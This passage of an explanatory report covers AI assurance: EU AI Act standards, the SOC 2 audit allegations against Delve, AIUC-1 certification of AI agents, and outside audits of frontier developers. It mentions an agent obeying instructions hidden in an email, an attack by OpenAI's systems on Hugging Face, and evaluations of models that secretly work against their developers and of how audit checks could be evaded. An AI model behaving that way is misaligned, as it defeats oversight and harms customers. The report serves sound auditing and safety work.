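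JTC 21 could not save time by adopting ISO/IEC 42001 for this purpose. The Commission assessed the standard and found it unsuitable for Article 17 because its overall objective and definition of risk differ from the Act's. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the AI Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm.

Suppose the application-ranking software places older people below equally good younger ones. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company decides how much of this risk to accept. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), instead defines quality as compliance with all the Act's requirements for providers, so the company can't meet the standard by setting a lenient limit of its own.

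EN 18286 also covers topics from the Act, such as a strategy for complying with the regulations and the reporting of serious incidents. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, it is meant only for providers, so a company that just buys AI would have little use for it. According to BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026), companies that already follow ISO/IEC 42001 don't have to start again, because the new standard shows how the two correspond.

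Both are still standards for how a company works. Under the Commission's checklist, harmonised standards should set requirements for the design and properties of products, rather than for a company's competence or resources. The exception here arises because Article 17 places a duty on the company. As a result, a buyer of ranking software can't use the first standard supporting the Act to test whether the software ranks people fairly.

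### Private committees and public rights

Whoever writes that test will help decide what counts as discrimination. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. Software that shortlists exactly the qualified people makes no mistakes, so it passes a fairness test that compares error rates between the two groups. But it fails a test that compares shortlisting rates, because it shortlists 50% of the men and 30% of the women. Whoever writes the standard has to decide which of these tests matters.

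Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates lobbying, objects to leaving such decisions to JTC 21. It says big technology companies dominate the committee, whose minutes and members' employers are not public. Early in 2025 the European Commission (2025) told the group that it was "not responsible for the content" that the standards organisations produce. The group complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions.

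The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in September 2025. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she found the Commission's answer hard to reconcile with recent court rulings. In 2016 the Court of Justice required the Commission to monitor the standards organisations' work in detail. In 2024 it held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public has an overriding interest in being able to read them.

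In its reply, the Commission accepted that it must monitor the work and review the results. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers. The Commission also pointed out that anyone can comment on a draft during a public enquiry, and that the European Parliament or a member state can object to a standard after it is cited. It defended a large role for industry because companies have the technical knowledge and are the main users of the standards.

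The Commission disputed the claim that industry dominates, citing a 2025 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the committee's experts. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing who the independents are, because a consultant may work for a technology company. The complaint asked for consultants to name their clients for this reason. The Commission also said it held no official statistics and could not see the experts' employers on the committee's platform.

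Some outside groups do influence the standards. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, leads the working group responsible for EN 18286, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU helps pay for this, with grants averaging €1.37 million a year to ANEC and €366,000 to the trade union confederation ETUC for all their work on standards. The environmental coalition ECOS gets €833,000, but the Commission has the impression that it follows the AI work only from a distance.

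The argument about secrecy is harder to settle. The Commission says that the public's right to read finished standards doesn't extend to drafts and minutes, because a draft has no legal effect, and that releasing these documents would harm the standards organisations' commercial interests. But by the time the public has a right to read a standard, the committee has already chosen between the two fairness tests. Anjinho noted in April 2026, in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court of Justice had not ruled on access to these earlier documents. Even ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) says that all ongoing projects are confidential.

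Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. In the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She still encouraged it to push the standards organisations to be more open and made several suggestions, but none of this is binding.

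The Commission has a chance to do more because it has proposed a new law on European standardisation to replace the one from 2012 (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*). A modest first step would be to require committee members to disclose their employers and clients. Outsiders could then see who had argued for each fairness test, though this wouldn't settle which test is right. The Commission could also write the rules itself, as "common specifications", if a standard proves inadequate. That would make it clearly accountable for them, but it would still need much of the same industry expertise.

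### The new deadlines

The rules for high-risk systems listed in the AI Act were due to apply in August 2026, before any harmonised standard was ready to cite. The EU postponed them with Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI. They now apply from December 2027 (Raposo, 2026, *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*). The rules for AI in regulated products move from August 2027 to August 2028.

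Accounts of when the EU adopted this regulation differ because adoption took several steps. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council took its decision on 29 June, according to the Official Journal text (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). The regulation is dated 8 July and appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. It entered into force three days later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

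Lawmakers' reasons for the delay included late standards and member states' slowness in setting up conformity assessment. Each country needs an authority to vet companies that want to become notified bodies, and until those authorities are working, a face-recognition company may have no notified body to apply to. The Commission lists designated bodies and the tasks each may perform in a public database called NANDO. Buyers can look up the number next to a CE mark there to check that the certifier is designated for that kind of product, since a well-known certifier may be designated for medical devices but not for biometric AI.

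The regulation also narrows the idea of a safety function to AI that its provider intends to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. This excludes AI that only makes a machine more convenient or efficient. The change avoids pointless assessment of harmless features, but it gives weight to the provider's own description of what a feature is for. The Commission can now also limit some of the Act's requirements for a product if another EU law already gives equivalent protection.

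Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates high-risk AI, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that the EU has mostly given itself more time. There is a good case for the delay, since a small company that had to assess itself without standards would have had to guess what "appropriate" accuracy meant. But the delay disadvantages job applicants, because for another 16 months companies can sell ranking software in the EU without meeting the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Software already on the market by the new deadline will be exempt from those requirements unless its design later changes significantly.

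### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The product-safety approach fits software with a stated purpose, such as ranking applicants, but fits general-purpose models poorly because their uses are open-ended. The Act therefore has separate rules for them, which have applied since August 2025 and involve neither a CE mark nor a notified body. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is one of these. Their providers must evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

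Independent experts wrote a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, that explains how to do this. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, but unlike a harmonised standard, it does not create a presumption of conformity. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

Under that chapter, a company has to bring in qualified, independent outside evaluators as well as testing the model itself. There are two exceptions:

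- The model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the full process.
- The company looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and couldn't find any.

A company that uses the second exception must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The exception is reasonable while so few organisations can do this work, but a company could make the job so unattractive that nobody applies. After release, signatories must normally give some independent evaluators free access to the model, including its most capable versions, to look for problems the first tests missed.

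The Code also requires checks within the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a provider has to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance about it. An internal audit team can provide much of that assurance.

The company chooses its outside evaluators, and no accreditation body accredits them. The Commission's AI Office has broader powers than these evaluators. If a provider's information is insufficient, or if the Office suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model and its source code. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine providers that refuse.

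## Certificates for customers and insurers: Underwriters Laboratories, SOC 2 and AIUC-1

Some companies have their AI products checked even when no law requires it, because a large customer won't sign a contract or an insurer won't offer cover without a check. Insurers have an unusually good reason to want accurate checks, since they lose money when a dangerous product passes. American fire insurers set up a testing laboratory for this reason in the 1890s. AIUC, a start-up that certifies and insures AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), hopes to repeat their success.

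### How fire insurers came to test electrical goods

In 1893 Chicago held a world's fair with tens of thousands of electric lamps. Electric wiring was new and often caught fire, and insurers had to decide whether to cover the buildings. They brought in William Merrill, a young electrical inspector from Boston. The next year Merrill opened a small laboratory in Chicago with money from local insurers and about $350 worth of equipment. It became Underwriters Laboratories, or UL, in 1901. (An underwriter decides which risks an insurer accepts, and at what price.)

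The insurers needed UL to be accurate, not just strict, because they paid for the fires if it passed a bad fuse and turned away buildings they could have covered at a profit if it failed a good one. Sharing a laboratory also made sense, because no insurer wanted to pay for tests that its competitors could use for free.

UL later got most of its income from manufacturers' fees, so it had the same conflict of interest as financial auditors. But manufacturers wanted UL's label because insurers trusted it, and insurers would have stopped trusting it if approved goods kept causing fires. UL's inspectors also visited factories to check that the goods on the production line matched the sample UL had tested. TÜV Rheinland never made this check on PIP's breast implants.

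Insurers could tell whether the tests worked because fires were frequent and easy to count. As an invented example, suppose they covered 100,000 buildings and 500 of them had an electrical fire each year. If approved wiring prevented a fifth of those fires, the insurers would see about 100 fewer a year, far more than chance would explain. Investigators could also often work out which part had failed, and UL could then change its test.

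### Are AI losses like fires?

An online shop might use an AI agent to answer customers' emails and issue refunds. If the agent is unreliable, every week it will issue refunds that customers aren't owed, and the shop can add up the cost.

Larger losses are harder to learn from. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 agents, and one in 100 causes a serious claim each year. A test that prevents a fifth of these claims would reduce them from ten to eight, and chance alone often produces a difference of that size. The insurer would need many years of claims to be sure the test worked, and by then the agents would be running on different models.

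AI losses can also happen at the same time, because many agents run on the same few models. If someone publishes an attack that works on one of those models, hundreds of insured agents could fail in the same week, whereas buildings in different cities rarely catch fire together.

An insurer also cares only about the part of a loss it has to pay. According to *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026), one premise of AIUC's business is that a $20 coding agent can cause $200 million of damage. If a policy pays at most $10 million, the insurer loses the same amount whether the damage is $10 million or $200 million, and gains nothing by testing for the worse case. The insurer also pays nothing for harm that leads to no claim, such as when a job applicant never learns that software unfairly rejected them.

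### What a SOC 2 report covers

Business customers ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report more often than for proof of insurance. The SOC 2 report contains an independent accountant's opinion on the controls that protect the supplier's systems and its customers' data. The criteria come from the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, and cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). Every report covers security, and the supplier chooses whether to add the others.

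There are two types of report:

- **Type I** covers whether the controls were suitably designed and in place on a particular date.
- **Type II** also covers whether they worked over a period, typically between three months and a year.

Suppose the supplier of the refund agent promises to cancel the passwords of departing employees within a day. For a Type I report, the auditor reads the rule and looks at how the supplier has set up its systems. For a Type II report, the auditor might also pick 25 people who left during the period and check when each of them lost access.

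A SOC 2 report contains an auditor's opinion, which can be unfavourable, although people often call a supplier that has a report "SOC 2 certified". The report can list failed tests even when the opinion is favourable, so a customer has to read it.

A clean SOC 2 report doesn't show that anyone has tried to trick the refund agent into paying out money. According to Tevora (2026), a security consultancy, the criteria in force in August 2026 dated from 2017, with guidance last revised in 2022. The AICPA published a draft revision in October. Umesh reports that it adds points on AI governance, model monitoring, poisoned training data and attempts to manipulate an AI system through its instructions. These are "points of focus", which help an auditor apply the criteria but are not separate requirements. The comment period ends on 15 January 2027. If the AICPA approves the draft, the new criteria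 will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, though auditors may adopt them earlier.

### The allegations against Delve

Delve, an American start-up founded in 2023, sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and similar audits. In March 2026 an anonymous employee of one of its customers accused it of faking much of the process (deepdelver, 2026, *Delve*). The employee relied partly on a spreadsheet that Delve had left public, which linked to hundreds of its customers' draft reports.

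After an earlier anonymous email, Delve's chief executive had already told customers that the claims were false and that their reports were valid. He wrote that the spreadsheet had become public through human error and linked to drafts. According to deepdelver, Delve told one customer that such drafts were only a starting point.

The leak contained 494 SOC 2 reports, and 493 of them include the same clumsy sentence about cloud infrastructure. This doesn't prove much by itself, since small software companies have similar systems and often use a template to describe them. But the auditor is supposed to write its own tests and conclusions after examining the evidence. According to deepdelver, some drafts contained the auditor's favourable conclusion before the customer had described its system or signed anything.

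All 259 Type II reports also stated that the auditor could not test the control for handling security incidents because none had occurred. That sentence is missing the same word in every report. The reports gave the same kind of reason for not testing what happens when key staff change or a customer leaves.

The reported absence of incidents could be true. If each company had a 99% chance of getting through its three-month period without one, all 259 would do so about 7% of the time. It is much harder to believe that no company had a significant change among its key people. Even if each had a 95% chance of no such change, the chance that all 259 had none would be about one in 600,000.

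An auditor could in principle have tested every company and kept the draft's wording, but the wording should then have changed for companies where somebody had left. The documents are strong evidence that someone reused conclusions without fitting them to each company, but weaker evidence of who knew. deepdelver is not a neutral witness, because their employer knowingly adopted inaccurate security policies and later lost sales when customers asked for proof.

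#### What a careful reader could have noticed

A buyer normally sees one supplier's report and can't compare it with hundreds of others. But if deepdelver's account is right, even a single report contained warning signs:

- **The result didn't match the control.** One control required the company to have cyber insurance. The auditor's result said only that no cyber incidents had occurred.
- **Nothing ever happened.** A growing company with no departing customers and no changes in key staff is unusual, and the auditor had left every control that depended on such events untested.
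- **The scope was wider than the tests.** One company said that its report covered all five areas, but the auditor had listed tests only for security.
- **The description could fit any company.** The text about cloud hosting stayed the same whichever provider the company used, apart from the provider's name.
- **The supplier couldn't produce the underlying documents.** The author's employer publicly claimed a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system, but had never had one.

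Buyers can also look up the accounting firm's licence and ask about its latest peer review. deepdelver alleges that the firms that signed most of the reports worked from India and had little more than mailing addresses in the United States.

The author says quite a few large companies ticked a box without opening the report. Insurers who relied on UL's label had to pay for the fires if it was wrong, but an employee who ticks a box for a new supplier seldom faces consequences for a data leak two years later.

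### AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) wants to give buyers a certificate backed by an insurer. It launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, according to *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025). Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, was an early employee of Anthropic, and another founder, Rajiv Dattani, had been chief operating officer of METR.

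Kvist compares AIUC with the independent bodies that crash-test cars, and says that "it's not Toyota that does the car crash testing". This is only half right, because American carmakers test and certify their own cars under federal rules, and the government and the insurers' institute, IIHS, run further tests. IIHS also doesn't sell insurance, and neither did UL.

AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, has more than 50 controls in six areas, which the security specialist Lenny Zeltser lists in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The examples here apply them to the refund agent:

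| Area | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Security | A customer hides an instruction in an email, and the agent obeys it |
| Safety | The agent gives dangerous advice about a product |
| Reliability | It invents a returns policy |
| Data and privacy | It sends one customer another's address |
| Accountability | Nobody can find out who approved a change to the agent |
| Society | Someone uses the agent to help plan an attack |

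An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how the supplier manages such risks, while AIUC-1 also includes tests of the agent itself. Sensiba, an accounting firm that assesses companies against AIUC-1, says the two overlap enough that a company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has a head start on AIUC-1.

### One certification, step by step

Fieldguide, which sells AI agents to auditors and consultants, announced its AIUC-1 certificate in May 2026. It already had an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a SOC 2 Type II report. The accounting firm Schellman, the first auditor that AIUC accredited, carried out the AIUC-1 assessment. According to Fieldguide (2026), the tests use thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents, and the agents' behaviour is tested again at least every quarter.

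For the supplier of the refund agent, the process would look like this:

1. The supplier decides which agent to certify, including which tools and data it may use. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so Zeltser warns that the supplier has a lot of freedom here.
2. It chooses and pays an auditor from those that AIUC has accredited.
3. The auditor collects evidence about the controls, such as the rule that a person must approve any refund above $500, and writes a report.
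4. AIUC attacks the agent. Its testers might pose as angry customers, forge a message from the shop's manager or hide instructions in an attached receipt.
5. If the results are good enough, AIUC issues the certificate. It tests the agent again each quarter, and the auditor returns after a year.

A test of this kind is much better evidence about an agent than a SOC 2 report, because someone has tried to make the product fail. The number of scenarios can still mislead. By the 3/p rule, 3,000 failed attacks support an upper limit of about one success in 1,000 attempts. But attackers can keep trying, and at that rate, one who tries 3,000 times has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Many scenarios are probably also variations on the same few incidents, which weakens the evidence.

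The quarterly tests are a clear advantage over the yearly visits that most certifiers make, but a supplier that updates its agent every week would still release about 13 updates between tests. The certificate also reflects only the annual audit, so Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the results of the latest quarterly test. A supplier can meet some controls on safety and society with documents alone, so buyers should ask what AIUC tested for those controls.

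Other certified companies include Cursor, which makes software for programmers, and Harvey, which sells AI to lawyers, according to the accounting firm KPMG. KPMG is also certified, for an agent that interviews its staff and writes up what they know. Aisha Tahirkheli of KPMG described the certification to CFO Dive as "evidence of rigor" but not immunity from risk. The financial software company BlackLine was certified in November 2026 (Bramwell (2026), in *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*).

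### The joint offering with American accountants

In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint certification, which they call the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). The Journal of Accountancy reports that it is in pilot and should launch fully in early 2027.

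The combination makes sense for a buyer. A tester might show that the refund agent resists attempts to trick it, while the accountant checks that a former employee can't log in and change its instructions. Accountants can also lose their licences and must follow professional rules on independence. But until suppliers adopt the revised SOC 2 criteria, nearly everything specific to AI in the joint certification will come from AIUC-1, so the certification's value depends on how far buyers can trust AIUC.

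### One company in five roles

UL tested products for many insurers and sold no insurance itself. AIUC combines roles that other schemes divide:

| Role | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the criteria | ISO and IEC committees | AICPA | AIUC |
| Approves the assessors | National accreditation bodies | State licensing boards | AIUC |
| Tests how the AI behaves | Nobody | Nobody | AIUC |
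| Issues the result | The certifier | The accounting firm | AIUC |
| Sells insurance based on it | Nobody | Nobody | AIUC |

Zeltser cites Zack Korman's objection that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. If AIUC makes the standard harder to meet, fewer companies get certificates and fewer buy insurance. If an auditor is too strict, suppliers can choose another, and AIUC has little commercial reason to object. Zeltser compares the arrangement with credit rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis.

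AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on claims if they certified bad agents. The rating agencies lost nothing directly when a highly rated bond failed, so they didn't have this reason to be careful. Large customers also have some influence over the standard through the AIUC-1 Consortium, which KPMG says includes more than 250 security leaders from big companies. These members want to avoid buying dangerous agents, but they can only advise AIUC.

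A separate body could accredit the auditors without weakening the founders' reply, because AIUC would still face claims on the agents it insured. An outside laboratory could also repeat a sample of AIUC's tests, much as engineers in Gujarat repeated pollution auditors' readings.

### Who pays if the certificate is wrong?

The reply works only if AIUC bears a large share of the losses. A company can arrange insurance without carrying the risk by selling other insurers' policies for a commission. According to Goldman, AIUC said at its launch that it was working with insurance partners but did not name them. Those partnerships suggest other companies carry at least part of the risk.

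A company that carries the risk has more reason to turn down a risky agent than one that only earns a commission. Suppose an insurer charges $100,000 to cover the refund agent, and claims will cost $150,000 on average. A company that carries the whole risk can expect to lose $50,000, so it should refuse the agent or charge more. A company that earns a 15% commission and carries none of the risk makes $15,000 by approving it. Its partners would eventually notice the losses and might drop it, but that could take years if serious claims are rare.

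AIUC also couldn't pay for a very large loss by itself. It had raised $40 million by September 2026, according to Neely, which is a fifth of the $200 million loss that one coding agent might cause. It would need other insurers to take on most of that risk, or a policy limit that left most of the loss with the customer.

AIUC could answer much of the objection by publishing what share of each claim it pays with its own money. US rules made after the 2008 financial crisis require a similar stake from companies that bundle loans and sell them to investors. They must usually keep at least 5% of the credit risk, so that they lose money if the loans go bad. A 5% share might not be enough for AIUC, because it also earns money from certification and, as a young company, may accept some losses to grow.

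Even an insurer that carries the whole risk can profit from a dangerous agent if the premium is high enough. Goldman reports that AIUC's prices are meant to reflect how safe each system is, as a car insurer might give a discount for airbags. The premium may therefore be a better guide to an agent's safety than the certificate, but buyers usually see only the certificate, which looks the same for an excellent agent and one that barely passed.

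### What other insurers are doing

Most professional and cyber policies used not to mention AI, so insurers and policyholders couldn't be sure whether it was covered. Insurers are now adding explicit coverage or exclusions. Several large insurers have added broad exclusions for algorithmic decisions or deepfakes, according to AI CERTs, a training company. Since January 2026, American insurers have also been able to add optional generative AI exclusions to general liability policies, using standard wording from the data company Verisk.

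Other insurers have added AI cover to their policies. Counterpart, an insurance start-up in Los Angeles, now covers harm that AI agents cause to its customers or to third parties, according to AI CERTs. In September 2026 the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to its intellectual-property policy, part of a programme it announced in June (Recamara (2026), in *CFC adds affirmative AI cover to its IP policy*).

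The exclusions give AIUC a market, since a company that loses AI cover under its ordinary policy may look for a specialist insurer. They also suggest that some experienced insurers don't yet think they can price these risks. AIUC may be able to price them better because it tests the agents it insures, but it has sold cover for less than 18 months and will need a record of claims to show whether its tests predict losses.

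Until then, a buyer can learn more from the terms of a supplier's policy than from knowing that the supplier is insured. The shop should ask which insurer would pay if the refund agent went wrong, up to what amount, and whether the policy excludes the failure the shop fears most. If a policy covers leaked addresses but excludes mistaken refunds, the insurer has no financial reason to care how well anyone tested the refunds.

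## Outside audits of frontier AI developers

Most of the AI agents that insurers might cover run on models from a handful of frontier developers, companies that build general-purpose AI at or near the highest level of capability at the time. If one of their models is dangerous, or someone steals it, it can harm people who never bought anything from the developer. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed that independent auditors use non-public information to check these companies' claims about safety and security. By December, METR had staff working inside Anthropic, and OpenAI had agreed to let in four outside organisations.

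### Why audit the whole company?

An auditor can be right about one model and still mislead people about the company that built it. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen.

An audit can mislead if it covers only a developer's best-behaved system. A developer runs many systems at once, including research models, previews for partners and versions adapted for single customers. An auditor might find the public chatbot well controlled without examining a newer model used by the company's engineers, which has fewer filters and permission to change the company's own code.

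Configuration drift happens when the company changes the model's instructions, filters or tools after the audit. These also affect how the model behaves. If in March an auditor tests an agent that has no access to email, and in April the company gives it access, the March findings no longer apply to the agent customers use.

The auditor has to examine the assembled system, because safe parts can combine into an unsafe whole. A model might refuse a harmful request in a single chat, yet contribute to the same harm when other software links many small tasks together. Conversely, strong controls can make a worrying model fairly safe to use.

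The fourth error is to check security at the wrong boundary. A developer may guard its public service well but carelessly store its model weights, the numbers set by training. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any of the filters the auditor had tested. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier developers have had AI research secrets stolen.

Timing is another reason to look beyond the finished model. Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a model's final version shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the worst risks arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally. It gives the example of this year's attack by OpenAI's systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack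 happened well before the stage at which outsiders usually test.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's models and the software around them, its computing hardware, and its decision-making together. Hardware records can expose omissions in what a developer discloses. If, hypothetically, a developer's chips could have done 100 units of work last quarter and its known projects account for only 70, the auditor should ask how the remaining capacity was used. Similarly, comparing gel purchases with implant production might have exposed the fraud at PIP.

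METR tried a company-level approach with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, and METR assessed the risk from AI agents working inside the company. An audit like this doesn't replace a product test. A hospital, for example, still needs error rates for the software it is buying, which an audit of the developer won't supply.

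### The four AI Assurance Levels

An audit can take three weeks or several years, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to help readers tell which kind they are looking at. In the table, "black-box" access means the auditor can mainly send a model inputs and study its outputs. "Grey-box" access reveals some of the model's inner workings, and "white-box" access reveals all of them. The last column gives estimates from January 2026, and those for the top two levels were made on the assumption that large investments would begin soon.

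| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | What it can mostly rule out | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box, plus some internal information about one system | Standard tests for dangerous abilities, a few trial attacks, document review | Dangers that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in the paperwork | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box, plus internal safety documents and staff interviews | Repeating some of the company's tests, comparing its policies with what staff do | Negligence and cherry-picked results in the areas examined | Early to mid-2026 |
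| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box for all models, and authority to examine anything | Continuous monitoring, review of major decisions as they happen | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything, including physical sites at short notice | Checks built into the hardware, several independent teams, rewards for whistleblowers | Deliberate deception, even by a company with great resources | Possibly late 2027 |

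Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. These sums are very small for frontier developers, so a shortage of qualified people is likely to be a bigger obstacle than the price.

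### Is the tested model the deployed model?

Take a claim that almost every other finding depends on: the model the auditor tested is the one customers are using.

At AAL-1, the company gives the auditor access to a model and states in writing that customers get the same one. The auditor mostly has to take this on trust. If the statement is wrong, the auditor may spend three weeks testing a version that nobody uses.

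At AAL-2, the auditor compares the two models, and can do so by building a statistical signature from the approved model's answers. Suppose that model answers a certain question with the word "blue" 60% of the time, while a cheaper substitute does so 40% of the time. If the auditor puts the question to the public product 100 times, chance will seldom move the number of "blue" answers more than ten from the expected 60 for the approved model or 40 for the substitute. The auditor would use many such questions, and could catch an engineer who had switched models to save money. But the check could fail if the company recognised the auditor's account and sent its questions to the approved model, or if the switch affected a product the auditor hadn't sampled.

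An AAL-3 auditor can inspect every model and automatically monitor what the company deploys, so switching models should raise an alarm whichever account is in use. The auditor still has to assume that the monitoring works and that nobody has tampered with it.

At AAL-4, the chips would produce cryptographic evidence of what they were running, so the auditor wouldn't rely on the company's own records. Several teams with no shared tools would check that evidence. Inspectors could visit a data centre at short notice and take sample chips apart to look for tampering. The company could still cheat using a method that nobody had foreseen.

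Even if the claim is true, the model may be dangerous. An AAL grades how much confidence people can have in the audit's conclusion, and that conclusion may be that the company's safeguards are very poor. Calling a developer "an AAL-3 company" would be misleading, since a more careful competitor might have had only an AAL-1 audit.

Unlike safety integrity levels and aviation's development assurance levels, AALs aren't tied to limits on failure rates. An AAL-2 auditor may confirm that a company reported its test results honestly without being able to say how often the model will fail in use.

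### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that the team's six members have company equipment and workspace. According to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Boero explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto METR's conclusions.

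METR's first published assessment from this period examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The work lasted eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave METR free use of its models.

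METR was able to publish its main conclusions, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know how much of the support is hidden, but they have to trust METR's reading of it.

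The arrangement is closest to AAL-2, because METR had months of access, internal records and staff interviews. Brundage and colleagues counted METR's earlier review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits, so the arrangement is a step up in about a year. But the first assessment covered only one question. An AAL-2 auditor would also repeat some of the company's safety tests and check how it decides whether to release a model. For AAL-3, METR would need authority to examine anything over several years, and an oversight body would need to read its unredacted reports.

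### Four arrangements at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access in September. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI announced on 16 November, sets out narrower arrangements. Under the general terms, assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. The placements on the AAL scale below are judgements based on the announced terms, since the work has barely begun.

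| Assessor | Access | Publication and redaction | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months, with selected models, training records and approved employees | Two reports. OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Between AAL-1 and AAL-2 |
| METR | One very large training run, including intermediate versions of the model and monitoring records | General terms | Between AAL-1 and AAL-2 |
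| Transluce | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected internal tests and safety documents | One report, covering released models only. OpenAI can ask for redactions | AAL-1 |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Publishes lessons as the work goes on, under the general terms | None |

Apollo will investigate whether models secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. The length of the work and the depth of access fit AAL-2, but an AAL-2 audit also covers company practices more broadly.

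Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it in interviews unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. This is a serious restriction because employees are often the best source on whether a company follows its own policies. The main safeguard in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that it declined.

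METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. It can set its own priorities within that run, which gives it more freedom than most outside testers have had. But it will see only that run, so it could miss problems in others. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models.

Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will examine whether OpenAI's internal tests catch behaviour such as deception. Some of its access, including to safety-case documents, goes beyond AAL-1, but the assessment lasts six weeks and covers one set of tests, which is too short and narrow for AAL-2. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce isn't taking payment, and it will publish which requests for access OpenAI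 refused. A fuller assessment should follow in early 2027.

Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Outsiders know least about these models, which are a large part of the reason for auditing the whole company. Readers of the public report will therefore see only the released part of OpenAI's portfolio, which is the first of the four abstraction errors. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report.

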